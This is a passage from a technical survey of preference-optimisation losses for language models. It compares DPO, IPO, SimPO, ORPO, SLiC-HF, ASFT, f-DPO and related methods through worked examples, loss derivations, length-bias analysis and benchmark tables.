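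Even then, the equilibrium may be the wrong goal, though its supporters value the variety of responses it allows. Liu and colleagues show that without regularisation it mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all others, and they regard this as a way to preserve minority preferences. Munos and colleagues make a similar argument using three groups of people who each favour a different response. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If one group becomes slightly smaller, a policy fully optimised against a reward model produces only one response, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly.

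Two details weaken this argument. RLHF with a KL penalty also shifts gradually, so the sudden jump comes from leaving out the penalty. And the equilibrium doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. If the first group shrinks to 23 per cent and the other two grow to 38 per cent each, the third group's favourite response falls to 23 per cent in the equilibrium, even though that group has grown.

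Koriyama and Liang object that the equilibrium is chosen for its performance against the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic when no such opponent exists. They propose a Markov chain instead. At each step, the chain draws the next response from the reference model, with more weight on responses that judges prefer to the current one. The aligned policy is the long-run share of time that the chain spends on each response. In the A, B, C example, with win rates scaled by the same beta of 0.1, the chain usually moves from A to C, then to B and back to A. It spends about 40 per cent of its time on A and 30 per cent on each of the others, so B appears almost twice as often as in the regularised equilibrium. The two solutions nearly agree when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, so the choice between them matters only for strongly cyclic preferences. Koriyama and Liang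 also cite proposals for games in which one player moves first and for games with more than two players.

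## What changes when the reference model is dropped?

DPO, IPO, KTO and the Nash methods score a response relative to a frozen reference model, while SLiC-HF, ORPO and SimPO use only the policy's own log-probabilities. Dropping the reference model saves some memory and computation, but the loss no longer depends on where the policy started, and a response's length and wording affect its score directly. ORPO and SimPO deal with length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which can rank two responses in the opposite order from summing them.

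### What the reference model costs and what it does

DPO needs four forward passes per pair. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, point out that a loss without a reference model needs only two. This saves less than half the training time, because the policy also needs a backward pass to compute its gradients, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the computation. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took roughly 20 per cent less time with SimPO than with DPO.

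Peak memory fell by only about 10 per cent in the same test, because a frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, whereas a model in training commonly needs about 16 for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. The absolute saving can still be large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. But DPO needs no more memory than SimPO if developers compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

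The reference model limits how far the policy moves. It also corrects for features that make a response likely or unlikely regardless of its quality. A long response, or one full of rare names, has a low log-probability under almost any model. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of this effect.

### SLiC-HF, ORPO and SimPO

SLiC-HF, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, developed for summarisation, has the loss

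L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ × log π(y_target|x)

The first term is the hinge given earlier. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the required lead δ can be a constant or depend on how much better the preferred response is. The second term trains the policy to imitate a target, either a human-written summary or the best of several summaries that the fine-tuned model generated. This term replaces the KL penalty and doesn't require a second copy of the weights. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier work on SLiC found that a KL penalty performed about the same.

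ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Hong and colleagues started from an experiment in which they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on preferred responses only. The log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose as well, because both kinds of response resemble each other and nothing in the loss penalised the bad ones. ORPO adds a penalty. Let P(y) = exp(log π(y|x)/|y|), where |y| is the length in tokens, so that P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)), the loss is

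L = −log P(y_w) − λ × log sigmoid(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

Averaging over tokens is what makes the odds ratio differ noticeably from the probability ratio. The probability P of a whole response is so small that dividing it by 1 − P would barely change it, whereas average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues argue that because the odds ratio is larger, it reaches a given value with less suppression of the dispreferred response, which matters while the model is still learning the basic style of the data.

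Using odds in the ORPO loss multiplies the gradient of log P by 1/(1 − P). This factor is about 1.1 at P = 0.09 and 10 at P = 0.9, so it amplifies updates for responses that are already likely under the policy. The ORPO paper incorrectly says that it amplifies updates when P is low.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) keeps DPO's logistic loss but replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

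L = −log sigmoid[(beta/|y_w|) × log π(y_w|x) − (beta/|y_l|) × log π(y_l|x) − γ]

The target margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Unlike IPO's loss, SimPO's doesn't penalize a larger lead. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Beta now only scales the reward, and no longer controls how strongly divergence from a reference model is penalized. It looks much larger than DPO's because SimPO divides it by the response's length, so a beta of 2 multiplies the log-probability of a 20-token response by 0.1.

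Gorbatovski and colleagues remark that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference policy. Such a policy gives every token the same probability, so every response has the same average log-probability under it, and subtracting that constant from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged.

CPO applies DPO's logistic loss to the summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a likelihood term for the preferred response. RRHF also adds a likelihood term, but its main term is a hinge on the difference between average log-probabilities.

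### The worked pair

The running pair shows how much the averaging matters.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20 | 26 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −52 |
| Average log-probability per token | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| P, the average token probability | 0.091 | 0.135 |
| Odds | 0.100 | 0.157 |

SLiC-HF's hinge is zero at δ = 1. Per token, however, the dispreferred response is likelier. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside SimPO's sigmoid is −4.8 + 4.0 − 1 = −1.8, and the loss is 1.95, compared with 1.31 if the two responses were equally likely per token. The log odds ratio is −0.45, so ORPO's odds term is 0.94, compared with 0.69 for a tie.

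DPO and SLiC-HF therefore treat this pair as correctly ranked, while SimPO and ORPO treat it as wrongly ranked. If the dispreferred response's log-probability stayed at −52, the preferred response's would have to rise from −48 to −40 to tie under SimPO, and to −30 to reach the target margin. At −30, the policy would generate the preferred response 3.6 billion times as often as the dispreferred one.

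Such disagreements are common. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that, in almost half of the training pairs its implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. They regard this as a mismatch between training and generation, because the average log-probability approximates the quantity that guides generation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats this argument in its account of SimPO.

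The argument fits beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by average log-probability, better than it fits ordinary sampling. The probability of sampling a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, with no averaging over tokens. In the running example, the model would therefore write the preferred response 55 times as often as the dispreferred one.

### Length bias

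A stronger reason to average log-probabilities over tokens is that totals depend on length. Suppose a preferred response has 26 tokens and a dispreferred one has 20, and every token has a log-probability of −2. The totals are −52 and −40, so a loss based on totals treats the preferred response as much less likely, even though the per-token averages are equal. To match the dispreferred total, the preferred response would need an average of −1.54 per token. Training on many such pairs inflates the probabilities that the policy gives to tokens in long responses. When the preferred response is the shorter one, its total is already higher, so the loss changes the policy little.

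Meng and colleagues tested this by removing parts of SimPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers. The win rates are length-controlled, which means they adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
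| SimPO with summed log-probabilities | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text and scored below DPO. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for this version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference log-probability removes part of the length effect. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean longer output, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

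SLiC-HF, which doesn't average, also had trouble with length. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on a dataset of human comparisons, the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect this happened because the data came from other models, since training on the model's own summaries converged. That version still raised the average length from 24 words to about 38, so length bias may have contributed in both cases.

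Averaging treats every token as equally important. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) questions this, finding that a small share of tokens produces most of the gradient and that these are usually tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. The method therefore applies SimPO only to tokens whose probability is below the response's average. The paper reports higher scores than SimPO with no extra computation, and less overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits the training objective at the expense of quality.

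### The original results

Zhao and colleagues compared summaries from their 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model with those from an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model. Human judges preferred the SLiC-HF summaries 66 per cent of the time when an 11-billion-parameter ranking model had selected the training pairs. When a reward model selected the pairs instead, judges favoured SLiC-HF by 56 to 44 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal length SLiC-HF and RLHF performed similarly.

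Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback with ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2, without length control, Llama 2 7B scored 9.4 per cent, compared with 7.7 for Llama 2 Chat 13B. Mistral 7B scored 12.2 per cent when trained on a cleaned version of the data and 11.3 on the original, compared with 11.0 for Zephyr-β, which uses DPO. The standard error of each score is about one point, so the Mistral results don't show that either method is better.

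The ORPO paper's more direct comparisons with DPO are hard to interpret. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6.4 per cent with ORPO and 0.8 per cent with fine-tuning and DPO, while the DPO version of Llama 2 produced output that the researchers could not evaluate. Others have trained usable models of this size with DPO, so the DPO baseline was probably at fault. In tests with smaller OPT models and a reward model as judge, ORPO's win rate over DPO rose with model size, from 42 per cent at 125 million parameters to 71 per cent at 1.3 billion on one dataset, and from 49 to 58 per cent on UltraFeedback.

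Meng and colleagues compared more methods and tuned the settings of each. They fine-tuned base models on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback. They also used released instruct models, for which they generated five new responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a separate scoring model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

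| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

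SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but the other four losses without a reference model all scored below DPO. Dropping the reference model therefore can't explain SimPO's lead. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, SimPO beat DPO by up to 7.5 points but lost once to CPO, whose answers were about 50 per cent longer on average. The methods' scores on MT-Bench hardly differed.

The best-known SimPO model, based on Gemma 2 9B, raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1 to 72.4 per cent. Meng and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to select its training pairs, so the loss wasn't the only improvement. When Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned all methods in one framework, SimPO's general advantage over DPO disappeared.

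### Does ORPO need its likelihood term?

ORPO's appeal was that it needed no separate fine-tuning stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues questioned this by comparing it with aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a loss that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. ASFT has the same likelihood term as ORPO, but its alignment term scores the two responses separately:

−log sigmoid(log odds(y_w)) − log sigmoid(−log odds(y_l))

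The sigmoid undoes the log-odds, so sigmoid(log odds(y)) is simply P(y). Writing P_w and P_l for the two averages, ASFT's alignment term becomes

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l)

and ORPO's becomes

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log[P_w × (1 − P_l) + P_l × (1 − P_w)]

Both contain −log P_w, the likelihood term that ORPO and ASFT also add separately. The last bracket in ORPO is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so its logarithm is at most zero, and ASFT is therefore an upper bound on ORPO. In the running pair, ASFT's alignment term is 2.55 and the extra logarithm is −1.60, which add up to ORPO's 0.94.

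ORPO's alignment term contains the likelihood term, but it doesn't necessarily keep the likelihood from falling, because the bracket also depends on P_w. If both average log-probabilities in the running pair fell by 1, ORPO's alignment term would drop from 0.94 to 0.92, while ASFT's would rise from 2.55 to 3.45. The algebra suggests that the separate likelihood term may be redundant, but only an experiment can show whether removing it helps.

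Gorbatovski and colleagues ran that experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. They used UltraFeedback for both stages so that the two-stage models would not see additional data, and they allowed the one-stage models up to two passes through the dataset. They also searched over learning rates for each version.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
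| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO with the likelihood term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO's alignment term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| ASFT in one stage | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then ASFT with the likelihood term | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then ASFT's alignment term only | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Separate fine-tuning helped only when the second stage left out the likelihood term, plausibly because this term keeps training the model to imitate after it has already learned to. In the running pair, the likelihood term pulls the preferred response's average log-probability up with a weight of 1, and the odds term pulls it up with a weight of 0.67 × λ. At λ = 0.1, the likelihood term's upward pull is about 15 times as strong.

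Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the original ORPO improved when it started from a fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned that model on UltraChat, which the one-stage version was not trained on.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied the log-odds in the ORPO and ASFT alignment terms by a coefficient beta, which the original losses lack. For Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on UltraChat, tuning beta raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 points with ORPO and 43.4 with ASFT.

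The gradients may explain why ASFT gained more. At beta = 1, ASFT raises the average log-probability of the running pair's preferred response with a weight of 1 but lowers the other's with a weight of only 0.16, so it stays close to supervised fine-tuning. At beta = 0.1, the weights are 0.61 and 0.52, apart from a common factor, so the loss contrasts the two responses much more evenly.

### What restrains the policy

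SLiC-HF, CPO and the original ORPO restrain the policy through likelihood terms, which keep the target responses probable but don't directly limit changes to the rest of the policy's behaviour. SimPO and the two-stage version of ORPO have no likelihood term, though their updates shrink as a pair's score improves and their training starts from a fine-tuned model.

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's stability to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models to new training. They found that the policy's KL divergence from the reference model stayed reasonably small. However, they measured it on the preferred responses in a held-out dataset, not on the policy's own responses, so they could have missed a large change in what the policy generates.

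Beta also gives less control than in DPO, where a large value keeps the policy near the reference model. In SimPO, a pair that starts in the wrong order stays that way until the policy changes, whatever the value of beta. The running pair starts with averages of −2.50 and −1.85, and a larger beta only strengthens the push to reverse their order. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that raising beta reduced divergence less in SimPO than in DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that losses based on odds do not begin near zero divergence at high beta.

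As Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's target margin γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The preferred responses also became less likely, and large values of γ eventually degraded the model. They saw no collapse with properly tuned settings but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

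A policy trained without a reference model may also give less varied answers. Hong and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. For Phi-2, the similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. This is weak evidence about the reference model, because the DPO version performed so poorly in their tests.

The reference model's usefulness also depends on its quality. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak one may not help, because a smaller beta improved DPO and SimPO on the Mistral base model even though the policy diverged more from the reference. Yet DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, performed better than the other methods when Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only 1 to 5 per cent of UltraChat. These findings are compatible if even a weak reference model corrects for length and wording,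 but keeping the policy very close to it limits improvement.

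## How do the losses differ when written in one form?

DPO and IPO apply different functions to the same number, beta × h. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, turned this observation into a family of losses. The loss for one pair is

L = f(beta × h)

where f can be any convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The logistic function log(1 + exp(−z)) gives DPO, the square (z − ½)² gives IPO, and the hinge max(0, 1 − z) gives a version of SLiC with a reference model. KTO, ORPO and SimPO need further changes, because they score responses differently or don't compare pairs.

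### Preference training as classification

Tang and colleagues derive the family of losses from reward modelling, which they treat as binary classification. A reward model classifies a pair correctly if it gives the winner the higher reward. A count of errors has no useful gradient, so statisticians replace it with functions such as the logistic or hinge loss, which penalise a reward difference with the wrong sign more the larger it is. Applying such a function to the reward difference trains a reward model, while applying it to the difference in implicit rewards trains a policy directly.

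The policy that minimises f(beta × h) is provably also the RLHF-optimal policy for the reward function that minimises the same classification loss. DPO, IPO and the hinge version therefore share RLHF's objective and differ in how they fit rewards to the labels. Like DPO's own derivation, this result is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution.

Three other loss functions from classification had no counterpart in preference training at the time: the exponential exp(−z), the truncated quadratic max(0, 1 − z)² and the Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(z))². The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex functions. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a bounded function that is convex over all real numbers must be constant.

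*Cal-DPO* (2024) and *BPO* (2024) also give the name SLiC to a hinge loss with a reference model, although the original SLiC loss, which *3D-Properties* (2024) reproduces, has no reference model. For the running pair at beta = 0.1, the hinge loss with a reference model is 0.4, and it keeps widening the margin until h reaches 10.

Tang and colleagues write IPO's loss as (beta × h − 1)², so their beta must be twice that of Azar and colleagues to give the same target.

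### Near zero and in the tails

Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the early behaviour depends on the shape of f near zero. For a smooth f,

L ≈ f(0) + f'(0) × beta × h + ½ × f''(0) × beta² × h²

which is a squared loss like IPO's. For DPO the approximation is 0.693 − 0.5 × beta × h + 0.125 × beta² × h², which is lowest at h = 2/beta. DPO at beta = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO with a target of 20, which corresponds to an IPO beta of 0.025. The approximation is still very close for the running pair, at 0.438 compared with an exact loss of 0.437. At h = 30 it gives 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.049.

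The hinge has no curvature around zero, so this comparison doesn't work for it. The next table shows how strongly each function pushes the margin up at beta = 0.1, as a percentage of its push at h = 0. Negative numbers mean training narrows the margin.

| Function | h = −20 | h = 6 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 176% | 71% | 24% |
| Square (IPO) | 500% | −20% | −300% |
| Hinge | 100% | 100% | 0% |
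| Exponential | 739% | 55% | 14% |
| Truncated quadratic | 300% | 40% | 0% |
| Savage | 74% | 65% | 10% |

The property in the right-hand column determines how far the policy can move. The logistic, exponential and Savage functions never stop pushing, while the other three stop or reverse. Tang and colleagues confirmed the difference on Azar's three-action problem with consistent labels. At beta = 1, the first three functions put all the probability on the winning action, while the other three kept the policy closer to the reference.

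The left-hand column matters when a label is wrong. If the policy has learned from other pairs to prefer the response labelled worse, the margin on the mislabelled pair is strongly negative. The exponential loss then gives that pair over seven times its initial influence, whereas the Savage loss reduces its influence below the initial level. KTO discounts such examples in a similar way to the Savage loss.

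### The best margin when judges disagree

Suppose that a share p of judges prefers y_w and that the two responses appear in no other comparison. The average loss is p × f(beta × h) + (1 − p) × f(−beta × h). Where f is smooth, setting the derivative to zero gives

f'(−beta × h) / f'(beta × h) = p/(1 − p)

For the logistic function and the square, this gives the best margins stated earlier, which are log(p/(1 − p))/beta for DPO and (p − ½)/beta for IPO. The hinge is made of straight lines, so for any p above one half, its average loss falls steadily until h = 1/beta and then rises unless the judges are unanimous.

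| Function, beta = 0.1 | 60% prefer y_w | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 4.1 | 13.9 | 46.0 | no finite value |
| Square (IPO) | 1 | 3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Exponential | 2.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 | no finite value |
| Truncated quadratic | 2 | 6 | 9.8 | 10 or more |
| Savage | 4.1 | 13.9 | 46.0 | no finite value |

The hinge loss's best policy depends on which response the majority of judges prefers, but not on the size of that majority. In the running pair, the reference model favours the dispreferred response, y_l, by 2 units. If 60 per cent of judges prefer y_w, the hinge loss's best policy is about 3,000 times as likely to produce y_w as y_l, and DPO's is 8 times as likely. IPO's best policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce y_l as y_w.

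For weak preferences, DPO's best margin is about four times IPO's at equal beta, the same factor as near zero. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO could start with a quarter of the old beta, but the best margins match only for weak preferences. At beta = 0.025, IPO's best margin is 12 when 80 per cent of judges agree and 19.6 when 99 per cent do.

KTO with equal weights follows the majority label and has no finite target. Unequal weights move the threshold away from 50 per cent. With a fixed baseline, λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, KTO raises any response for which more than 40 per cent of the labels are "desirable".

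Tang and colleagues cite a classification theorem which says that, for any smooth convex f with a downward slope at zero, the best prediction for a pair has the same sign as the majority preference. The theorem assumes a model that can score every pair independently. A policy's margins are differences between the scores of individual responses, so they aren't independent, and the guarantee can fail with three responses. In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, A beats both B and C, but DPO and IPO raise B more than A, and the hinge loss ties A and B at 1/beta above C.

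### How much the function matters in training

Tang and colleagues compared all six functions on summarisation, using policies with fewer than a billion parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training pairs and later judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same preferences. They varied beta and the learning rate and compared checkpoints with a fixed opponent. As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. The peak win rate, and the KL divergence at which it occurred, were similar for all six functions.

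On Tang's scale, the best beta was about 1 for the square and the truncated quadratic and about 10 for the others. The curvature at zero can't fully explain this difference, because on that scale it predicts the same beta for the exponential as for the square. The best beta for the exponential was instead about 10, as it was for the logistic function, which suggests that the tails matter more.

In a second experiment, they trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 as the judge. All six functions worked best at a beta between 0.1 and 1 and reached similar peak performance, so the predicted difference in the best beta appeared in only one of the two experiments. In both experiments, choosing beta well mattered more than choosing f.

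The experiments also tested how these losses limit divergence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) likens the first-order term of the expansion to a reward signal and the second-order term to a KL penalty. The second-order term penalises h², averaged over pairs in the dataset. When the pairs come from the policy itself, the gradients of this squared penalty and the true KL penalty point in the same direction. On a fixed dataset, the two gradients can differ, so the squared penalty can fall while the KL divergence rises.

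In the language-model runs, the KL divergence and the squared penalty rose together when beta was large but moved apart when it was small. Tang and colleagues add that the KL divergence varied by an order of magnitude more, which could cause instability. The ranges they report don't support that difference in variation. The KL divergence goes from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3, so the KL divergence is ten times larger, but both vary by a factor of 100.

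### Changing the divergence: f-DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changed the score and kept DPO's logistic function. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with another f-divergence, a measure of the form

D(π, π_ref) = average of φ(u) over responses from the reference model, with u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. (Wang and colleagues call this function f, but it is unrelated to Tang's f.) Solving for the reward as in DPO gives beta × φ'(u) plus a constant that cancels within each pair, so the loss is

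L = −log sigmoid(beta × [φ'(u_w) − φ'(u_l)])

Choosing φ(u) = u log u gives the usual KL divergence, which Wang and colleagues call reverse KL. The slope of φ is then log u + 1, which turns the formula into DPO. Forward KL swaps the policy and the reference model, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each with their average.

| Divergence | Score φ'(u), without constants | Preferred response (u = 7.4) | Dispreferred response (u = 0.018) | Loss at beta = 0.1 |
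|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u | 2 | −4 | 0.437 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.6 | −3.3 | 0.517 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −0.1 | −54.6 | 0.004 |

Under forward KL, the preferred response's score is already close to zero, which it can never exceed. A small change in the log-probability of the dispreferred response affects the loss about 400 times as much as the same change for the preferred one. These scores also make the loss depend on each log-ratio separately, so f-DPO with a new divergence falls outside Tang's family.

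Forward KL keeps more variety than DPO because unlikely responses lose probability much more slowly. If 90 per cent of judges prefer y_w, DPO's best policy at beta = 0.1 multiplies the odds of y_w over y_l by 3.5 billion. Under forward KL, if y_w stays at its reference probability, y_l falls only to 1/23 of its reference probability. Wang and colleagues report that changing the divergence let them trade reward against response variety.

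The derivation needs φ' to have an inverse and to be undefined at u = 0. For the divergences in the table, the slope falls without limit near zero, so the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. The chi-squared divergence, φ(u) = (u − 1)², has a slope of −2 at zero. Its optimal policy can give a bad response a probability of exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines how low the reward was. Adding chi-squared to the KL divergence would avoid the problem, because the logarithm in the KL term's slope still falls without limit. Liu and colleagues report that later work used chi-squared regularisation, which is more aggressive than KL, to reduce over-optimisation. *f-PO* generalises the training objective itself with f-divergences and includes DPO and the related method EXO as special cases.

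### The losses side by side

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as cases of a single objective, which it attributes to Azar and colleagues. The formula it prints is actually Tang's, which applies a function to the margin, whereas Azar's objective applies the function Psi to a preference probability. The paper's theorem covers only DPO, IPO and the hinge loss.

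Classifying the other losses also requires knowing how each scores a response, whether it compares pairs, and what reference model and data it uses. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the first two as their axes. The table includes two further variants. DPO with an offset subtracts an amount from beta × h before applying the logistic function, and *AMaPO* (2025) describes this amount as the difference between two scores from an external reward model. Cal-DPO adds squared terms to a logistic loss on h. These terms pull the log-ratios of the two responses towards +1/(2 × beta) and −1/(2 × beta).

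The last column uses the running pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −4. It keeps the settings from the earlier sections, with beta = 0.1 for the losses that use a reference model, so the values aren't comparable across rows.

| Loss | Score of a response | Outer function | Pairwise or pointwise | Reference model | Data | Running pair: value and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratio | logistic | pairwise | yes | pairs | 0.437; widens the margin |
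| DPO with an offset | log-ratio | shifted logistic | pairwise | yes | pairs with a quality gap | widens the margin |
| IPO | log-ratio | square | pairwise | yes | pairs | 1; narrows the margin to 5 |
| Hinge with reference | log-ratio | hinge | pairwise | yes | pairs | 0.4; widens the margin to 10 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | −1/u | logistic | pairwise | yes | pairs | 0.004; mainly lowers y_l |
| Cal-DPO | log-ratio | logistic plus squares | pointwise | yes | pairs | 10.0; moves log-ratios towards +5 and −5 |
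| KTO | log-ratio minus baseline | sigmoid | pointwise | yes | single labels | 0.475 and 0.378; raises y_w, lowers y_l |
| NCA | log-ratio | log-sigmoids | pointwise | yes | pairs | raises y_w to a log-ratio of 6.9, lowers y_l |
| APO-zero | log-ratio | sigmoid | pointwise | yes | pairs | raises y_w, lowers y_l |
| SLiC-HF | log-probability | hinge plus likelihood | pairwise | no | pairs and target texts | hinge 0; only the likelihood term acts |
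| CPO | log-probability | logistic plus likelihood | pairwise | no | pairs | raises y_w, lowers y_l |
| RRHF | average log-probability | hinge plus likelihood | pairwise | no | ranked responses | reverses the per-token order |
| SimPO | average log-probability | shifted logistic | pairwise | no | pairs | 1.95; reverses the per-token order |
| ORPO | log-odds of average token probability | logistic plus likelihood | pairwise | no | pairs | odds term 0.94; raises y_w, lowers y_l |
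| ASFT | log-odds of average token probability | log-sigmoids plus likelihood | pointwise | no | pairs | alignment term 2.55; raises y_w, lowers y_l |
| Online IPO, IPO-MD | log-ratio | square | pairwise | yes | fresh pairs, preference model | as IPO, if the label is the same |
| SPPO | log-ratio to the previous policy | square | pointwise | previous policy | fresh samples, preference model | moves a response that wins 80% to +3 (η = 10) |
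| Nash-MD-PG | win rate minus KL penalty | none (policy gradient) | pointwise | yes | fresh samples, preference model | raises a response that wins 90% to +4 |

Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise because its squared terms fix each log-ratio separately. Nash-MD-PG compares two responses to estimate a win rate but updates the probability of only one.

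### Can a program decide which losses are equivalent?

*Opal* (Gaikwad, 2025), later retitled *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tries to determine algebraically which methods are equivalent. It writes each method as a margin between two responses and checks three conditions. The margin must be a difference between two scores, any weight on it may depend only on the prompt, and the outer function must be strictly monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls. If a method passes, a program shifts its scores to average zero and computes a short code from them. Methods with the same code count as equivalent. Of 33 methods, 25 pass and reduce to 14 forms. The largest group of equivalent methods has ten members, including DPO, SPPO and Nash-MD.

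Several of these classifications conflict with the table. Gaikwad marks IPO as having a monotone outer function, but IPO's squared loss falls until h reaches 1/(2 × beta) and then rises. For the pair in the running example, DPO raises h while IPO lowers it.

Losses with the same scores can have different optima even when their outer functions are all strictly increasing. According to an appendix, the gradients of such losses have the same sign, so the losses must have the same stationary points. The logistic and exponential functions, with their signs reversed to make them increasing, are counterexamples. Their gradients have the same sign for any single label, but when 80 per cent of judges prefer y_w, the conflicting labels balance at a margin of 13.9 for the logistic function and 6.9 for the exponential.

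The claim that SPPO equals DPO relies on describing SPPO as a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. The SPPO loss described earlier is a squared error between each response's log-ratio and a target that depends on that response's win rate. If both log-ratios in a pair fell by 8, the DPO loss would stay the same, but the SPPO loss would generally change. SPPO is closer to IPO because its targets imply a margin of η × (difference in win rates). This margin matches IPO's optimum against the previous policy when η = 1/beta.

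Nash-MD isn't equivalent to DPO either, since their optimal policies differ widely in the earlier cyclic example. Writing Nash-MD as a difference between fixed scores leaves out the opponent, which the method was designed to account for.

Gaikwad also groups SimPO with ORPO. This is partly right, because log-odds rise with average log-probability, so the two scores always rank a pair in the same order. But no single scaling factor makes their margins equal for every pair. With average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds difference is twice the log-probability difference, while in the running example it is 1.1 times as large. The losses also differ in ORPO's likelihood term and SimPO's target margin.

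A more basic problem with the original version of *Opal* was that it required the reference model's contribution to be the same for all pairs. Its DPO example used a constant of 0.1. In real DPO, the contribution is the reference model's log-probability gap, which differs from pair to pair, so DPO would have failed the test. The later version fixes this by including the reference log-probabilities in each response's score.

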